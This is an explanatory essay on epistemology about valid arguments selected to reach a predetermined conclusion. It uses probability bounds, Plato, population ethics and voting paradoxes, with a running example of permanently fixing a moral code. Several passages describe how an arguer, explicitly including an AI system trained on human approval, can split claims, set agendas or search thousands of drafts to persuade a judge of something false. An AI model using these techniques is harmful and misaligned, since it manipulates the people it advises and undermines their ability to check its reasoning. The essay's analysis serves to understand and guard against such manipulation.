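# Selected arguments: when every premise looks acceptable and the arguer chose them for that reason

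## The problem: a valid argument chosen by someone who wants you to accept it

A selected argument is one that someone picks from many arguments for a predetermined conclusion because it looks best to the intended audience. Lawyers and lobbyists present selected arguments for a living, and most people have done so at least once, when writing down reasons for a decision they had already made. These arguments are hard to deal with because they may contain no lies or logical errors. A careful listener can check one line by line, find every line acceptable, and still end up believing something false. The subject belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. Artificial intelligence has made it more pressing, since an AI system can draft and compare far more arguments than a human advocate has time for.

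In this report, the *arguer* is the person or AI system that chooses which argument to present and presents it. The *judge* is whoever has to decide what to believe after hearing it, whether one person, a committee or another AI model.

### Validity, soundness and credence

In logic, an argument is a set of statements, the premises, that someone offers in support of another statement, the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises, as in one of the encyclopedia's examples: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This is valid because the premises would guarantee the conclusion if they were true. A sound argument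 is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. For example, every whale is a mammal and every mammal breathes air, therefore every whale breathes air.

A judge can check an argument's validity from its form alone, but to check soundness the judge has to know enough about the world to tell whether the premises are true. A judge who knew that much would often not need the argument. Showing that an argument is unsound also does not refute its conclusion, since unsound arguments can have true conclusions.

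Outside mathematics, judges are rarely certain of a premise. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain, and the remaining 0.2 is the uncertainty of the claim. Credences have to be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. That person should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so a person who buys both spends $105 to win $100.

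A *target conclusion* is one that the arguer set out to support before looking for arguments. In *The Bottom Line*, an essay on self-deception, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a driver with squealing brakes who doesn't want to pay for new ones, and so looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. Suppose the driver thinks of a dozen and offers the best to a worried passenger: brakes that passed an inspection this year are safe, these passed in March, so these are safe. This selected argument is valid, and the passenger accepts both premises and gets in. The passenger has relied on *premise-by-premise approval*, which means accepting a conclusion because the argument is valid and each premise, taken alone, seems acceptable. Yudkowsky argues that what happens to the driver depends on the rule that picked the conclusion, in this case "never repair anything expensive", and not on the reasons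 found afterwards, which don't affect the brakes.

### An adviser argues for fixing a moral code

The example that runs through the following sections has higher stakes. Let K be a moral code, a body of rules about how people ought to treat one another, and suppose that the present generation has some means of fixing K permanently, so that nobody can revise it later. An adviser argues that doing so is right:

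1. Later people are better off under K than under the codes they would otherwise adopt.
2. K will govern them if people fix it now, and not otherwise.
3. Fixing K violates no right of anyone alive.
4. Fixing K violates no right of anyone not yet born.
5. An act that makes later people better off and violates nobody's rights is right.

Therefore it is right to fix K permanently.

The argument is valid. The first two premises imply that fixing K makes later people better off. The third and fourth imply that fixing K violates nobody's rights if, as the example assumes, the dead have no rights at stake. The fifth premise then yields the conclusion.

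Each premise is also plausible. K may well be the most humane code yet devised, and moral codes do drift when nobody works to preserve them. People now alive go on living by rules they already accept. People who do not exist yet have no other code to lose. As for the last premise, it is hard to say what could be wrong with an act that benefits people and wrongs nobody. A doubter could object to each of these remarks, but none is silly, and someone who heard them one at a time might agree with each.

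The judge in the example starts with a credence of 0.2 in the conclusion. This is reasonable because earlier generations were confident of codes that allowed slavery, and a judge who remembers this will suspect that the present generation has its own large mistakes, which a permanent code would preserve. The adviser then sets out the premises, and the judge considers each one and gives it a credence of 0.9. When asked about the conclusion again, the judge still feels that 0.2 is about right.

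Tickets of the kind the Stanford Encyclopedia uses show that these credences are inconsistent. The judge has a credence of 0.9 in each of the five premises, so should pay $90 per premise for a ticket worth $100 if that premise is true. A credence of 0.2 in the conclusion means a credence of 0.8 in its denial, so the judge should also pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the conclusion is false. The six tickets cost $530. They cannot all pay out, because if all five premises are true, so is the conclusion, and the sixth ticket is worthless. At most five pay out, for $500, so the judge loses at least $30 whatever happens. The sure loss is only a symptom of the inconsistency, which is there whether or not the judge likes to gamble.

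The judge must therefore change at least one of these credences. If the judge keeps a credence of 0.9 in each of the five premises, the credence in the conclusion must rise to at least 0.5, because the doubts about the premises add up to only 0.5. The adviser would then have moved the judge from strong doubt to at least even odds on an act that nobody can undo. If the judge keeps the credence of 0.2 in the conclusion, the credence in at least one premise must fall, although the judge looked at each premise and could not say what was wrong with it. The judge could also make smaller changes to both. Any of these changes can make the credences consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one over the others. How the adviser came by this argument is relevant to the choice, but none of the five premises is about that.

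### Adeimantus's complaint

The judge's discomfort dates back at least to Athens in the fourth century BC. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues by question and answer that philosophers should rule. Glaucon grants him every step, but Glaucon's brother Adeimantus objects. He says that nobody can contradict Socrates, yet his listeners think that each question leads them a little astray because they are unpractised at this kind of argument. In Benjamin Jowett's translation "these littles accumulate", and by the end the listeners find their original opinions overturned. Like weak draughts players whom an expert has shut in, they have no move left, but they still do not believe the conclusion.

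Translators differ over what Adeimantus says next. In Jowett's version, the silenced hearers are in the right all along. In Paul Shorey's, on the classical texts site Perseids, the outcome of the game doesn't affect the truth. Shorey's version is easier to defend, because losing an exchange to a better player is little evidence of who is right. The loser may still be wrong, since beginners feel trapped by good arguments too.

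Adeimantus appeals to observation as well as to the feeling. He says people see most lifelong philosophers turn into cranks or worse, and the best of them become useless to their cities. The hearers therefore have some evidence against the conclusion even if they can't find the bad step. The judge in the example is in a similar position, because the record of confident and mistaken moral codes existed before the adviser began to speak.

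Sean McAleer, in *The Philosopher’s Virtues*, his commentary chapter on this part of the dialogue, notes that Adeimantus objects to none of Socrates' particular claims but reports that the listeners feel outmanoeuvred and unpersuaded. McAleer finds the same reaction earlier in Polemarchus, whom Socrates leads from the view that justice means helping friends and harming enemies to the absurd result that the just man is a kind of thief. Polemarchus no longer knows what he meant, but he keeps his definition. McAleer thinks there were good reasons to resist the absurd result that Polemarchus could not see. In his notes, Shorey adds the example of Hippias, who in another of Plato's dialogues admits each step and still mistrusts the conclusion. He also cites Francis Bacon's remark that the syllogism compels assent without taking hold of the things themselves.

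In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that if a false argument would sound just as convincing to him as a true one, he should not treat its convincingness as evidence and should keep the opinion he had before. He applies this rule mainly to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments; in most other matters he trusts his own reasoning. He thinks a less educated person would be right to apply it far more widely, since almost anyone could argue such a person into anything.

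### What a selected argument is not

McAleer says that Adeimantus does not accuse Socrates of bad faith, and the accusation would often be wrong for selected arguments too. An adviser who sincerely believes all five premises is not lying, and may believe the conclusion more firmly than any of them. The adviser also doesn't need a fallacy. If "better off" meant "more prosperous" in the first premise and "morally better" in the fifth, the argument would be ambiguous and a patient judge could notice, but the phrase keeps one meaning throughout. The adviser could also have appealed to emotion, say by describing in detail the misery of great-grandchildren under some crueller code. A judge could set such a description aside, but the adviser's argument doesn't contain one, so the judge still has the whole argument to assess.

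This is why the usual precautions help so little. The judge can check the facts, check the logic and wait until the next morning, and the adviser's argument may pass each time. The problem is how the adviser found it. Suppose the adviser drafted two hundred arguments for fixing K, dropped every one with a premise this judge wouldn't accept, and kept the one that was left. Someone else might have started with no view about K, come upon the same five premises, and followed them to a conclusion they didn't expect. The two arguments would be identical word for word, but the adviser's would be weaker evidence that fixing K is right.

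Selection does not show that the conclusion is false, though. A mathematician who knows that a theorem is true and chooses the proof students will find easiest to follow does them no harm. Yudkowsky similarly warns that his story about the brakes is a caution about one's own thinking, not an all-purpose reply to conclusions one dislikes. A judge who threw out every argument from someone who wants it accepted would have to ignore nearly everything that lawyers, campaigners and worried doctors say.

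### Moral advice from a stronger reasoner

A judge can eventually check most kinds of advice against what happens. For example, brakes hold or fail, a program passes its tests or crashes, and a forecaster builds up a record. But when an adviser says whether it is right to fix K permanently, there is no known correct answer to compare the reply with. Waiting would not help much, because if people do fix K, later generations will judge the decision by K's standards and will probably approve of it whether or not it was a mistake.

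An AI adviser makes this worse in two ways. First, somebody who wants a population to accept K could give a system K and a description of the audience, and ask for the most convincing case. Second, training can cause the problem without any ill will. Developers who train a system on human ratings can easily ask raters whether an argument convinced them, but to find out whether it was correct they need an independent check, and in moral philosophy they mostly have none. A system trained this way may become better at winning agreement than at being right, even if its goal is to help.

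Researchers and philosophers disagree about how bad the prospects are. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but is fairly hopeful. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He argues partly that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could grade AI systems somewhat above their own level, those systems could grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning and try not to let their agreement with the conclusion affect the grade.

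Judging the quality of the reasoning may work for a system that is honestly looking for the answer. It is a weaker safeguard against an arguer with a target conclusion, who selects arguments whose reasoning will look good to the judge. Bentham's Bulldog raises a related difficulty, that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might argue equally well and never converge. He also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that depends less on the graders' taste. Developers would build several AI systems with different ways of forming beliefs, test them on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the most successful system the moral questions. This gives the judge a track record to go on, though, as Bentham's Bulldog grants, good methods for checkable questions may not be good methods for moral ones.

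In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett studied how people respond to AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons, while bad reasons could make it less persuasive. People judged each answer separately, giving little weight to how well the system had done before. Landes and colleagues worry about a habit of accepting whatever advice seems good enough. Participants had some protection because reasons that looked bad put them off, but an arguer who chooses reasons to win their acceptance will have discarded those before the conversation starts.

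## Why approving each premise does not amount to approving the conclusion

The judge who gave each of the adviser's five premises a credence of 0.9 had to raise the credence in the conclusion to at least 0.5, or else trust the premises less. The figure of 0.5 comes from a general rule about valid arguments: the uncertainty of the conclusion is never greater than the uncertainties of the premises added together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes, in 1966, but the philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of probability around it, and *Adams's bound* is a convenient name. If u stands for uncertainty, A1 to An for the premises and C for the conclusion, then

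u(C) ≤ u(A1) + u(A2) + … + u(An).

### Adams's bound

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) gives a proof that needs almost no algebra. In a valid argument with a single premise, such as "it's square, so it has four sides", the conclusion is true in every possibility where the premise is true, so it is at least as probable as the premise. An argument with several premises becomes an argument of this kind if we join the premises with "and". The remaining step is to find out how improbable the joined premise can be.

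Edgington illustrates this with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise inside. The lengths represent the probabilities of two claims, and the stretch where the matches lie side by side represents the probability that both claims are true. The matches measure 1.7 end to end, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The uncertainty of the two claims together is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of their separate uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2. The same reasoning applies to that overlap and a third match, and so on for any number of matches. Five matches of length 0.9, for example, must all overlap along at least 0.5 of the box.

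If the judge gives each of the five premises a credence of 0.9, the credence that all five are true depends on how the judge's doubts are related. It is only 0.5 if no two premises could be false together, because each premise then fails in a separate tenth of the possibilities. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth or falsity of some has no bearing on the others, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It reaches 0.9 only if the errors coincide, so that the premises are either all true or all false. A judge who is 90% sure of the adviser's whole case because each premise seemed 90% sure has in effect assumed that the errors coincide, and it is hard to think of a reason why they should.

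Adams and Levine point out in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that the worst case is peculiar because it requires very strong dependence between the premises. We usually think of premises as separate pieces of information, and don't expect the failure of one to tell us much about the rest. So 0.5 is the lowest probability the conclusion could have, not an estimate of its probability.

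These figures give the credence that every premise is true. The conclusion may be more probable than that, because it can be true for reasons the argument doesn't mention. Suppose the adviser's fourth premise is false because people not yet born have a right to revise their moral code. Fixing K could still be right if the codes they would otherwise adopt were monstrous enough. If a judge has a credence of 0.59 in the five premises together, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that fixing K is right if some premise is false, their credence in the conclusion should be about 0.63.

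A valid argument therefore sets a minimum probability for the conclusion but no maximum. If the argument has one premise with a probability of 0.9, the conclusion's probability can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1. With five such premises, it can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study this kind of widening, in which extra premises make the conclusion less precise.

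Valid arguments are still useful. In Edgington's paper, a sceptical student concludes otherwise, and a friend who works on probability corrects her by pointing out that if two premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable. This guarantee weakens as the premises become more numerous or more doubtful. To guarantee 90% for a conclusion that rests on five premises, a judge needs an average credence of 98% in them, which is hard to reach for claims about rights and the welfare of future people. With ten premises at 90% each, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

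Small errors in the judge's credences add up in the same way. Edgington grants that people don't have exact degrees of belief and that the numbers are an idealisation, useful as long as small differences between them don't matter. In a five-premise argument they do matter. A credence of 0.92 in each premise guarantees at least 0.6 for the conclusion, which is above even odds, but a credence of 0.88 in each guarantees only 0.4. I doubt that anyone can tell by reflection whether their confidence in a moral premise is 0.88 or 0.92.

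Uncertain premises threaten a conclusion less when it doesn't depend on all of them. Adams and Levine imagine a survey of 1,000 people in which each report of the form "this person is a Democrat" has an uncertainty of 0.02. The reports don't guarantee any probability above zero that all 1,000 are Democrats. But they guarantee a probability of at least 0.8 that more than 900 are, however the errors are distributed, because that claim can be true even if many reports are false. The adviser's argument lacks this redundancy, since its conclusion no longer follows if any one of the five premises is removed.

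### The preface paradox

A sensible person can accept every claim on a list and still reject the list as a whole. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an everyday case. Academic authors customarily take responsibility for any errors that remain in their books, and occasionally one admits in the preface that there are bound to be some. Such an author believes each statement in the book, or would have taken it out. But the author has written other books, and readers have sent in corrections, so the author also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in the new book is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each of them seems reasonable.

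Makinson's tentative solution is that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admits this has the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them, and it isn't clear which.

The paradox is easier to resolve with degrees of belief. Suppose the book contains 500 statements and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. The author should then expect about five errors, and if the errors are independent, the chance that there are none is less than 1%. These credences are consistent. The paradox only looks severe if belief is all or nothing, because then it seems obvious that someone who believes each of two things should believe both together. Edgington argues that this principle is nearly right when used once, but that each further use adds a little uncertainty.

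She gives a starker example, the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but it is false that they all will. Only one ticket can win, so no two premises can be false together. The premises' uncertainties therefore add up to exactly 1 and the conclusion's probability can fall to zero, which is the worst case that Adams's bound allows.

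A judge listening to the adviser can take the same attitude as the preface writer. If the five premises are independent and the judge gives each a credence of 0.9, there is a 41% chance that at least one is false. If an impatient adviser went through the list asking "Is it this one you reject?", the judge could answer "probably not" every time and still have grounds for doubt. Adeimantus complained that Socrates' small steps accumulate, and uncertainty does accumulate in this way over a long argument.

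The comparison with the preface is limited, though, because this argument has five premises rather than 500. Doubts of 0.1 about each premise are too small to justify the judge's original credence of 0.2 in the conclusion. To stay at 0.2, the judge would need an average credence of 0.84 or below in the premises.

### Splitting a claim to get it past a threshold

Hardly anyone assigns a probability to each step of an argument. People tend to decide whether a step is good enough and, if they accept it, treat it as settled. Suppose a judge accepts any claim with a credence of at least 0.9. An arguer can exploit this rule without changing the judge's mind about anything.

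Suppose there are six serious candidates for the best moral code anyone has devised, K and five rivals, and exactly one of them is the best. The judge has a credence of 0.6 that it is K and 0.08 for each rival. If the adviser asks whether K is the best, the judge will not accept that claim, because 0.6 is well short of the 0.9 needed for acceptance. So the adviser asks about each rival instead. The judge is 92% sure that each one is not the best, and so accepts all five premises. Given that one of the six is the best, these premises together imply that K is, a claim the judge would not accept if asked directly.

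The trick also works for claims with much less support. If eleven codes were equally likely to be the best, the judge would be about 91% sure of each premise ruling out one of K's ten rivals. After accepting all ten premises, the judge would accept that K is the best code while being only about 9% sure of it. An adviser with a different favourite could do the same for any of the other ten codes, so a judge who follows this rule can reach contradictory conclusions depending on which adviser comes first.

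The steps don't have to rule out rivals. Any claim with a credence of 0.6 can also become a chain of five steps in which each has a credence of about 0.9 if the earlier ones are true, because 0.9 multiplied by itself five times is just under 0.6. A stricter judge is harder to exploit, but only in the sense that the argument has to be longer:

| Judge's threshold for accepting a step | Steps needed for a claim at 0.6 | Steps needed for a claim at 0.2 |
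|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 161 |

Few people would sit through 161 steps in conversation, but a book can easily have that many. It may also be difficult to find natural-sounding steps that divide the doubt so evenly. If most of the doubt falls on one step, the judge will notice that step and reject it. An arguer who wants to avoid this has a reason to keep redrafting until no premise looks much worse than the others.

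### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, the obvious remedy for approving each one separately, can also go badly wrong, and a sceptic can exploit it just as the adviser exploits a threshold. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how someone can list many stages that an outcome has to pass through, give each a moderate probability, multiply the probabilities, and announce that the outcome is very unlikely.

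The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He named six stages that Trump had to survive, from the early free-for-all to the endgame at the convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to a little under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 74%, and he went on to win. According to the article, the low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a great many people. The more likely mistake was to think that a candidate who had already survived four stages would still have only a 50% chance of surviving the next.

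The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given that the first is true*. Multiplying their separate probabilities instead is a mistake unless the claims are independent. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule find it hard to follow, because imagining that an unlikely candidate has won four stages changes our view of the candidate much less than seeing it happen would.

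The adviser's argument shows how the correction can go in either direction. Suppose the judge doubts the third and fourth premises for the same reason, that people may have a right to revise the moral code they live under, in which case fixing K would wrong both the living and the unborn. Then the two premises are either both true or both false, and multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 would count one doubt twice. The judge doubts the fifth premise mainly on the assumption that there is no such right, because the fewer rights people have, the easier it is for an act to be wrong without violating any. So a judge who grants the third and fourth premises should become slightly less confident of the fifth, at about 0.89. If the first two premises are independent of the others, the credence that all five are true is about 0.65, compared with 0.59 from plain multiplication.

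Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people forget other routes to the same outcome, and so treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. He didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital partly contradicts this, noting that Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in the last stage never took place. The equivalent mistake with arguments is to treat one's credence that all the premises are true as one's credence in the conclusion.

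His third complaint is that most of us avoid very high probabilities, especially if we have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Suppose a claim deserves a credence of 0.9 and a critic divides it into ten stages, each of which should get about 0.99 given the earlier ones. A cautious judge who never goes above 0.9 for any stage will give the whole claim at most about 0.35, and will think that estimate is modest. Anyone who wants the claim to look improbable therefore has an incentive to add more stages.

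Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason in this way at all. I think this goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem and all three complaints are about what people put into it. Several readers made similar points in the comments under his post. One asked whether the supposed fallacy was breaking a question into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. Another passed on a recollection that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Yudkowsky had also cited an estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. Jeff Kaufman, who made that estimate, granted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method. By then he had produced a revised estimate that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed, where excessive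 caution does the most damage.

The objection is still partly right, because the number of steps can affect the judge's conclusion. Extra steps help the person arguing for the claim if the judge approves steps one at a time, but they help the person arguing against it if the judge multiplies cautious guesses of each step's probability. In both cases the judge can also estimate the claim's probability directly and compare the answers, though a mismatch shows only that something is wrong, not which estimate to trust.

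### When a group votes on the premises

Committees and courts often decide by going through a list of considerations and voting on each. They can run into the same problem even if no member is in any doubt. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a company owned by its employees, who have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a safety measure, perhaps a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable, and not otherwise. Three employees have these opinions:

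| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each employee's views are consistent, yet every premise passes by two votes to one and nobody thinks the employees should give up the pay rise. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already found a version of it in courts. A majority of judges may hold that a contract was valid, and a different majority that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only one judge in three finds the defendant liable.

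The table is another instance of Adams's bound. If we treat the share of employees who accept a claim as its probability, each premise has an uncertainty of one third. A different third of the employees rejects each premise, so the uncertainties don't overlap, and they add up to 1. With more premises, the majorities can be larger. Suppose a council of five considers the adviser's argument, each member rejects a different premise, and none has another reason for fixing K. Every premise then passes by four votes to one, but no member believes that fixing K is right.

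A group in this position can vote in two ways. In *premise-based* voting, it votes on each premise and adopts whatever conclusion follows, so the employees give up their pay rise and the council fixes K. In *conclusion-based* voting, the members do their own reasoning and vote only on the conclusion, so both proposals fail unanimously. List and Pettit also mention overruling the majority on one premise, which makes the group consistent, but the group must then decide which premise to overrule.

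List and Pettit prove that no voting rule avoids this choice. No rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, count all members equally, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a collective view that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows from it. Groups reach collective views by giving up one of these demands. They may talk until their opinions fall into a pattern for which majority voting gives a consistent result, let one person decide, or, as in premise-based voting, give some propositions priority over others.

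There is a decent argument for premise-based voting, because it gives the group reasons it can state in public and apply to later cases. This matters a good deal to a court or a promotions committee. But it can also commit the group to a conclusion every member thinks is wrong, and that risk is harder to justify when the person who wants the decision also wrote the premises. Conclusion-based voting is safer then, provided the members judge the conclusion as a whole. If they each privately approve it because every premise passed their own threshold, the vote will count the same mistake several times.

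### Who chooses the list of premises

Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows how the choice of premises can reverse a group's conclusion. The chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that a majority believes they won't. The chair therefore replaces that question on the agenda with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would mean inflation. One member says yes to both. A second thinks growth would bring inflation but doesn't expect any growth, and a third expects growth without inflation. Both propositions pass by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise, even though no member has changed their mind or voted insincerely.

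The chair in this example might be honest, and even right about inflation. Dietrich deliberately leaves the motive open and asks only what opportunities an agenda-setter has.

The adviser before the council of five has the same kind of opportunity, and so does an opponent. Put to the vote separately, each of the five premises passes by four votes to one. Suppose the opponent drafts the ballot and combines the last three into the single premise that fixing K violates nobody's rights, living or unborn, and that an act is right if it makes later people better off and violates nobody's rights. Three members reject some part of this, so it fails by three votes to two. Premise-based voting then no longer leads to fixing K, even though neither the argument nor any member's opinion has changed.

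Dietrich finds that almost no better procedure could prevent this. Suppose we require that no change of agenda can reverse a collective judgement, even one that the group never votes on but that follows from its votes, as in the central bank's case. Once an agenda contains more than one issue, the only rules that meet this requirement either copy a single member's opinions or give the same answer whatever anyone thinks. Dietrich also considers a weaker requirement, which protects implied judgements only if every member shares them. Even then, if the rule also respects unanimous opinion, one member has to dictate the outcome on almost every agenda with more than two issues. The exceptions are agendas whose propositions form a chain, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1%, at most 2%, and so on.

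These results assume that members have fixed opinions on every proposition, including those that never reach the agenda, and that the wording of the agenda doesn't influence those opinions. Dietrich notes that if it did, agenda-setters would have further ways to manipulate the outcome. The results also show only that a suitable agenda can exist. To find it, the chair had to know how each member would vote on questions nobody had yet asked. An adviser who knows the council well and drafts two hundred arguments for fixing K can check each list of premises against the members' likely votes before showing them any.

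## How a search can find a plausible argument for almost any conclusion

An adviser who drafts two hundred arguments for fixing K needs only one that the judge will accept. The search can succeed even if the conclusion is false, because acceptable arguments for false conclusions are fairly common. Some rely on contradictions among the judge's convictions. The judge accepts others because the adviser makes many attempts, keeps the draft that looks best, or uses a word whose meaning changes partway through.

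### Convictions that cannot all be true

Suppose three claims each seem right, but they can't all be true. Any two of them then imply that the third is false. An arguer can pick whichever claim they want to refute, use the other two as premises, and have a valid argument in which every premise seems right. Six such claims yield six arguments, one against each claim.

The judge in the running example already has a set like this. It consists of the adviser's five premises and the claim that it is not right to fix K, which the judge had given a credence of 0.8. The adviser uses the premises to refute that claim. An opponent could instead combine the claim with every premise except the fourth and conclude that fixing K violates the rights of people not yet born. Both arguments are valid, and the judge finds every premise of both plausible.

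Adams's bound limits how plausible the claims in such a set can be. If a judge's credences are consistent, the uncertainties of claims that can't all be true add up to at least 1. The average credence can therefore be at most two thirds for three claims, 0.83 for six and 0.99 for a hundred. Larger sets are more useful to an arguer because each premise can look nearly certain. Real judges often exceed these limits, as this one did with an average of 0.88, because they rate each claim before they notice the conflict.

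Philosophers have studied sets of this kind closely in population ethics, which compares possible populations that differ in size and in how well their members' lives go. A person's *welfare* is how good their life is for them. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) calls welfare neutral if it equals that of a life with nothing good or bad in it, positive if it is higher, and negative if it is lower. A life with positive welfare is worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name *Repugnant Conclusion* to the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population in which every life is barely worth living. Those lives might consist of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak. Many people find the conclusion very hard to believe.

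Arrhenius has proved several theorems to the effect that no ranking of populations can satisfy every member of some plausible set of conditions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of them. Suppose that whole numbers measure welfare, with 0 for a neutral life, 1 to 3 for lives barely worth living, and 100 for an excellent one. The second theorem uses three principles:

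1. *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
2. *Dominance Addition*: if everyone in an equally well-off population becomes better off, and new people with lives worth living join them, the result is at least as good as before.
3. *Inequality Aversion*: if some people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to be at a given level in between.

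Suppose a million people are at level 100. By the second principle, raising them to 101 and adding 99 million people at level 1 is at least as good. By the third principle, moving everyone to level 2 is at least as good again, provided the added group is large enough. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare will think 99 million is enough, since the total is 200 million either way. Someone who gives more weight to the best-off may want a larger group, but under the third principle some number is large enough. Finally, by the first principle, raising everyone from level 2 to level 3 is better. So 100 million people whose lives are barely worth living are better than a million people whose lives are excellent. The same steps work for any starting number, so the three principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

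Thomas presents this as an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius presents the same result as a conflict between the three principles and a condition that rules the Repugnant Conclusion out. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the choice between them affects which claim the reader ends up doubting. *In Defence of Repugnance* treats the Repugnant Conclusion as something Parfit proved, and counts the intuition against it among the best candidates for revision. If forced to choose, the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson would rather give up the principle that adding lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes a population worse.

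Giving up a principle may only send the arguer to look for another argument. In the 2000 paper, Arrhenius drops the principle about adding lives and shows that six other conditions still conflict:

- A population is better than another of the same size if all its members are better off than anyone in the other.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
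- For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one whose life is slightly worse than neutral is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
- The Repugnant Conclusion is false.
- It is never better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare.
- A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

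Any five of these principles imply that the sixth is false. If a judge has learned to distrust one principle, an arguer can therefore look for a theorem that doesn't need it. This theorem also has an easily missed premise that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Arrhenius grants that the proof fails without this premise, but doubts that people who care only about welfare have a good reason to give it up.

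### Small steps to an unwelcome conclusion

A *spectrum argument* moves from one end of a scale to the other by small steps, each of which seems acceptable. Thomas's proof of the first theorem is an example. It replaces the second and third principles with one called *Quantity*: for any population of equally well-off people, there is a larger population, one level lower, that is at least as good. A drop of one level lowers a person's welfare by about as much as going without a gram of chocolate. Applying Quantity 98 times takes us from a million people at level 100 to a vast number at level 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, the same number of people at level 3 would be better still, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows again.

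Each step is hard to object to, because each person loses so little and so many more people get lives worth living. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, explains how a step can still fail. There may be some level of welfare, well above a life barely worth living, at which no number of people would be better than the original population. If so, one step in the series must reach or cross that level, and that step is not an improvement however many people it adds.

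If the judge is sure that such a level exists but has no idea where it is, each of the 98 steps has about a 1% chance of being the bad one. As in the lottery paradox, the judge can then have a credence of 0.99 in every step and still be certain that the series as a whole fails. Broome compares this to a row of coins, each heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect. Somewhere in the row the coins stop being heavier than average, but nobody could find the place by comparing neighbours.

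### How many attempts a search needs

The adviser doesn't have to know any population ethics to find an argument that works. Trying a great many drafts may be enough. Suppose each draft has a probability p of passing, meaning that the judge would accept every premise and find no fault in the logic. If the drafts are independent, the probability that all N of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so

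probability that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 5,000 drafts that each have one chance in a thousand, this comes to 99.3%.

| Chance that one draft passes | 200 drafts | 1,000 drafts | 5,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 86.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18.1% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |

A human advocate might, with effort, write the number of drafts in the first column, while an AI system could easily write the number in the last. As a rule of thumb, if each draft has a probability p of passing, an arguer needs about 3/p drafts for a 95% chance that at least one passes, so halving p only doubles the number of drafts needed.

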